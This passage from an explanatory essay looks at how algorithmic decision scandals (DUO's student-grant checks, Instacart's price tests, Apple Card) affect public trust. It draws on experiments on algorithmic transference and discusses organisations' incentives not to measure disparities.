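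A failure at one organisation may also hurt others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* with 13 experiments and 3,724 participants. In one, people read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong, and the second group rated how likely a person there was to do so. On a seven-point scale, the averages were 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (*d* = 0.36). Two further experiments, one with a nationally representative US sample and one with technology workers, gave almost the same effect.

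People who had read about a failed algorithm were also less willing to apply for public services that used an algorithm (*d* between 0.27 and 0.55). The largest effect was on trust. After reading about mistakes in a police system for preventing child abuse, 200 participants rated their trust in another police department that used either an algorithm or a person for the same work. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 when the department used an algorithm and 4.02 when it used a person (*d* = 1.13).

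We can't conclude that the failure reduced trust by 1.5 points, because everyone in the experiment read about a failure and we don't know how much they would have trusted the second department without one. They may already have disliked the idea of an algorithm doing this work, as Bigman and colleagues' participants disliked hiring algorithms before they heard about any discrimination.

Longoni and colleagues found some evidence that a general dislike of algorithms is not the explanation. In one experiment, they told some participants that different states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common. With this information, the gap between the mistakes participants expected from an algorithm and from a person fell from 0.89 points to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. The information should not have reduced a general dislike of algorithms, so people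 probably generalise from one failed system to others because they assume that algorithms are much alike. But the experiment measured expected mistakes, not trust, so the size of any loss of trust remains unknown.

Telling people that a person would make the final decision also removed the effect. They rated the chance of a mistake at 4.30, compared with 5.39 for an algorithm alone. That reassurance could be misplaced, because DUO's staff made the final choice of whom to visit and increased the disparity.

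Most of the stories concerned clear mistakes, such as a false accusation of fraud. Longoni and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect would be the same when people can't tell if a decision was wrong. With a disparity, people usually can't tell, and critics and the organisation may still disagree after the figures are published.

### Customers and students after a scandal

Reactions to an imaginary company may not predict what people do when their own groceries or grants are at stake. Instacart's sales allow a rough check. In the third quarter of 2026, orders were up 10% and their total value 15% on the year before (secwatch.observer, *Instacart to be acquired by DoorDash for ~$17B*, 2026, summarising a company filing). In August the company had said its growth had accelerated over the past three quarters (StockStory, *Instacart (NASDAQ:CART) Exceeds Q2 CY2026 Expectations,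 Stock Soars*, 2026), though most of the first of those quarters came before the exposure.

If many customers left in anger, others more than replaced them. But sales might have grown faster without the scandal, and nobody can observe whether they would have. Instacart also ended the tests quickly, which may have kept some people from leaving. Others may have stopped trusting the service but kept ordering because it was convenient. According to Fintool, a Consumer Reports survey found that 72% of recent Instacart users didn't want the company to charge customers different prices for any reason. The survey result measures disapproval of the practice, and people who disapprove may still order.

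Even a clear fall in sales would have been hard to interpret, because in the same fortnight Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to settle an unrelated FTC case about delivery fees and subscriptions. Its share price did fall after news of the pricing investigation, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), but investors may have worried more about fines or new laws than about shoppers' trust. Those legal concerns remain. Law360's *Tech Prices, Driver Networks Hang Over DoorDash Tie-Up* reports that the FTC was launching an investigation into surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set prices, just as DoorDash announced its plan to buy Instacart.

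Students can't get their grants from another agency, so the number of grant applications would be a poor measure of their trust in DUO. After the scandal, the ministry and DUO held 11 meetings with a total of 83 students. Bruins wrote that some had felt defenceless and that their trust "has been damaged". He added that for many, the checks had been one of their first dealings with the government. The 83 are a tiny share of the roughly 22,000 people visited since 2012, and those with the strongest feelings may have been the most likely to attend. Their accounts are good evidence that the checks damaged some people's trust, but not of how many people lost it or for how long.

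Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people about an organisation every year and comparing those it later turned out to have treated badly with similar people elsewhere. For DUO, they would have had to start before 2023, when the agency did not yet know there was a problem.

### Disparity, duration, concealment and response

People could lose trust because of the disparity itself, because it lasted so long, because the organisation hid it, or because the organisation responded badly. The four cases differ in all of these respects, so they can't show how much each one matters, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

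A scandal can happen without a proven disparity between groups. The New York regulator found no unlawful discrimination at Apple Card, and nobody has established that any group paid more at Instacart. In both cases, people were angry that others had received something better and that they couldn't find out why. A scandal can also start soon after a product launches. The Apple Card complaints began within three months.

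The longer a disparity lasts, the more people an organisation has to compensate, which largely explains the size of DUO's bill. Neither Bigman nor Longoni and colleagues tested whether people also resent a ten-year disparity more than a one-year one.

The effect of concealment is even harder to isolate. DUO apparently didn't know about its disparity, Instacart knew about its tests but didn't tell shoppers, and the Dutch tax authority gave parents blacked-out files. The tax authority's case had the most serious political consequences, but the authority had also done the most harm, so it is unclear how much its secrecy contributed to them.

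The speed of a response depends partly on the problem. Instacart could end its price tests with an announcement, whereas the Dutch government had to find and repay thousands of people. One scandal can also shape the response to the next. Bruins said he wanted to learn from the effort to compensate parents in the childcare benefits affair, and he offered DUO's students refunds without requiring each to prove their case. The earlier loss of trust might have made him more generous.

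An experiment could separate the four factors by giving people different versions of one story. The story could include a disparity between groups or only unexplained differences between individuals, lasting one year or ten. The organisation could have known or not known, and could apologise or deny it. That makes 16 versions. To detect an effect of *d* = 0.26 for one factor with 80% power, the researchers would need about

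4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 464

participants in total, because every participant's answer counts towards the estimate for every factor. Finding out whether an apology works less well after concealment would take about four times as many if the difference were the same size. The same design could test whether an independent audit restores more trust than the organisation's own assurances.

### The incentive not to measure

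An organisation that looks for a disparity may find one, and then has to fix it or explain why it hasn't. The record of what it found could also help someone sue, as with New York's hiring audits. If it doesn't look, it saves the cost of an audit and can say truthfully that it knows of no problem. In Bigman and colleagues' results, a company also gets less praise for fair hiring when an algorithm is responsible, which is a further disincentive to look.

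The organisation has to weigh this against the chance that outsiders will make the comparison. If *p* is the chance of exposure, *C* is its cost and *K* is the cost of finding and fixing the problem early, acting early is cheaper when *K* < *pC*. If DUO had put the chance of exposure at only 1% in 2012, and the cost at €141 million, the expected cost *pC* would still have been €1.4 million. Asking Statistics Netherlands for the group totals that auditors eventually used would probably have cost much less.

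DUO couldn't have known that figure in 2012, though, and the people who would have funded the comparison weren't the ones who later dealt with the consequences of not having it. Three successive governments handled the apology, the refunds and the compensation. A manager who expects to change jobs within a few years has a reason not to investigate, even if the organisation would benefit from an answer.

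Well-known scandals may also give a misleading idea of the risk. They show the consequences of exposure, but organisations whose disparities nobody discovered have faced no such consequences and appear in no list of cases. This is another selective labels problem, and it makes *p* very hard to estimate. There may be many such organisations. Holstege and colleagues cite a warning from the chair of the Dutch data protection authority that discriminatory rule-based algorithms are "around every corner" in the government's executive agencies. If so, most have so far escaped exposure, and a cynical manager could conclude that not looking for disparities is a reasonable risk, but the harm falls on applicants like Amina whether or not anyone finds out.

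The Apple Card case suggests that measuring disparities can help protect a lender even when it doesn't prevent criticism. Goldman Sachs was able to give the regulator its data and a reason for each decision, and the investigation ended without a finding of discrimination. It might have avoided much of the anger by giving customers those reasons at the start. Amina's bank could tell her which factors lowered her score and publish approval rates by group, with margins of error. Knowing the factors would let her correct a mistake in her file, but she would need the approval rates to learn whether people like her do worse in general.

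But a check that is too narrow can make matters worse. DUO's 2019 review may have made it easier to ignore the student who complained two years later that inspectors had singled him out for his background.
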